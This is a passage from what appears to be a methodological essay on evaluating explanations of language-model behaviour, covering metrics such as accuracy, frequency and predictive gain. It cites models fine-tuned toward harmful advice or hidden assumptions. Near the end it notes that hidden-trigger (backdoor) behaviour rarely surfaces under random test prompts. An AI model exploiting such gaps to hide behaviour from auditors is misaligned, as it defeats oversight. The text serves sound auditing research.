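To measure generalisation, they generate hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and test them on 500 others. For each new prompt, a judge reads both models' responses and decides whether the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, stronger in the other model, or absent. If this happens $r$, $w$ and $z$ times,

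$$\text{frequency} = \frac{r+w}{r+w+z}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{r}{r+w}$$

One of the models was a version of Qwen that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could still be as low as about 80%. A single score that subtracted incorrect verdicts from correct ones, as a share of all prompts, would also be 3.4%. A nearly useless hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would get the same score. Reporting accuracy and frequency separately distinguishes the two hypotheses.

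Three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis is on a scale from 1 to 5. When two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were compared, one method produced the hypothesis that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0 for abstraction. Another method's hypothesis, that the newer version uses more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that form these tables, scored 1.33. Both methods found a real change, since tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older one's. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and trust the rankings more than the absolute scores.

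None of these measures lowers the score for missing a difference. In another test, researchers had fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume that its user is female. Both methods missed this and instead reported shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. One hypothesis about factual errors scored well, with an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%, even though it missed the assumption about the user's gender.

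### When good predictions do not show faithfulness

A reader can often predict a model's behaviour without an explanation. Most people would guess that a news summary will include the main event. The evaluator should therefore also measure how well the reader predicts without the explanation and report the improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

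If a reader predicts correctly 81% of the time with the explanation and 76% without it, the explanation has removed about a fifth of the reader's errors. Limpijankit and colleagues don't compare predictions with and without explanations in their main experiments, so we can't tell from their precision of 0.8 for summaries how much the explanations helped. Giving the reader another model's explanation of the same task would also be a useful test. If that works equally well, the original explanation describes how such tasks are usually done and reveals little about the model itself.

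An explanation that helps predict a model's behaviour may still give a rule that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model recommends an endoscopy for everyone with a blocked nose, but says it does so because the symptoms have lasted over three months. Limpijankit and colleagues keep only new patients who have all the features that the explanation relies on. They would all have had symptoms for over three months, so the prediction would always be right. Only a patient with a shorter illness could show that the duration didn't matter. A prediction test therefore needs cases in which the stated reason is absent, which the counterfactual tests provide.

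An explanation that predicts behaviour correctly may still misdescribe the process behind it, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. A model might explain an addition by the method taught in school, carrying digits between columns, but arrive at the sum in another way. If both methods always give the right answer, the evaluator can't tell them apart by changing the numbers and has to intervene inside the model. If the methods make different mistakes, hard cases may show which one the model uses. Siegel and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers build tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, then change the input in ways that affect only some of those routes.

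A false claim can also go undetected because it applies to none of the test inputs. If a claim applies to 3.4% of prompts, like the one about harmful advice, there is about an even chance that it applies to none of 20 random prompts. With 87 prompts, there is a 95% chance that it applies to at least one. Random prompts are much less likely to include a hidden trigger. Goel and colleagues' models bring up a topic only after a code, so a report with an invented code would predict their behaviour on ordinary prompts as well as one with the real code. Evaluators can state, for each claim, how many test inputs could have proved it wrong. Claims that no input could have proved wrong belong with the additional claims that a reference can't settle.

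Poor predictions don't prove that an explanation is false either. A model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to train less hard, and correctly explain that exertion was the likely cause. If the next patient has the same pain but has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may attribute the pain to the supplement. The explanation was right about the first answer but didn't cover the second case. The model that assumes its user is female is harder to assess. Kempf and colleagues found that only a small share of their prompts could elicit the assumption, and that even with those prompts it appeared rarely and inconsistently. A correct report of the assumption would therefore have given it a very low frequency.
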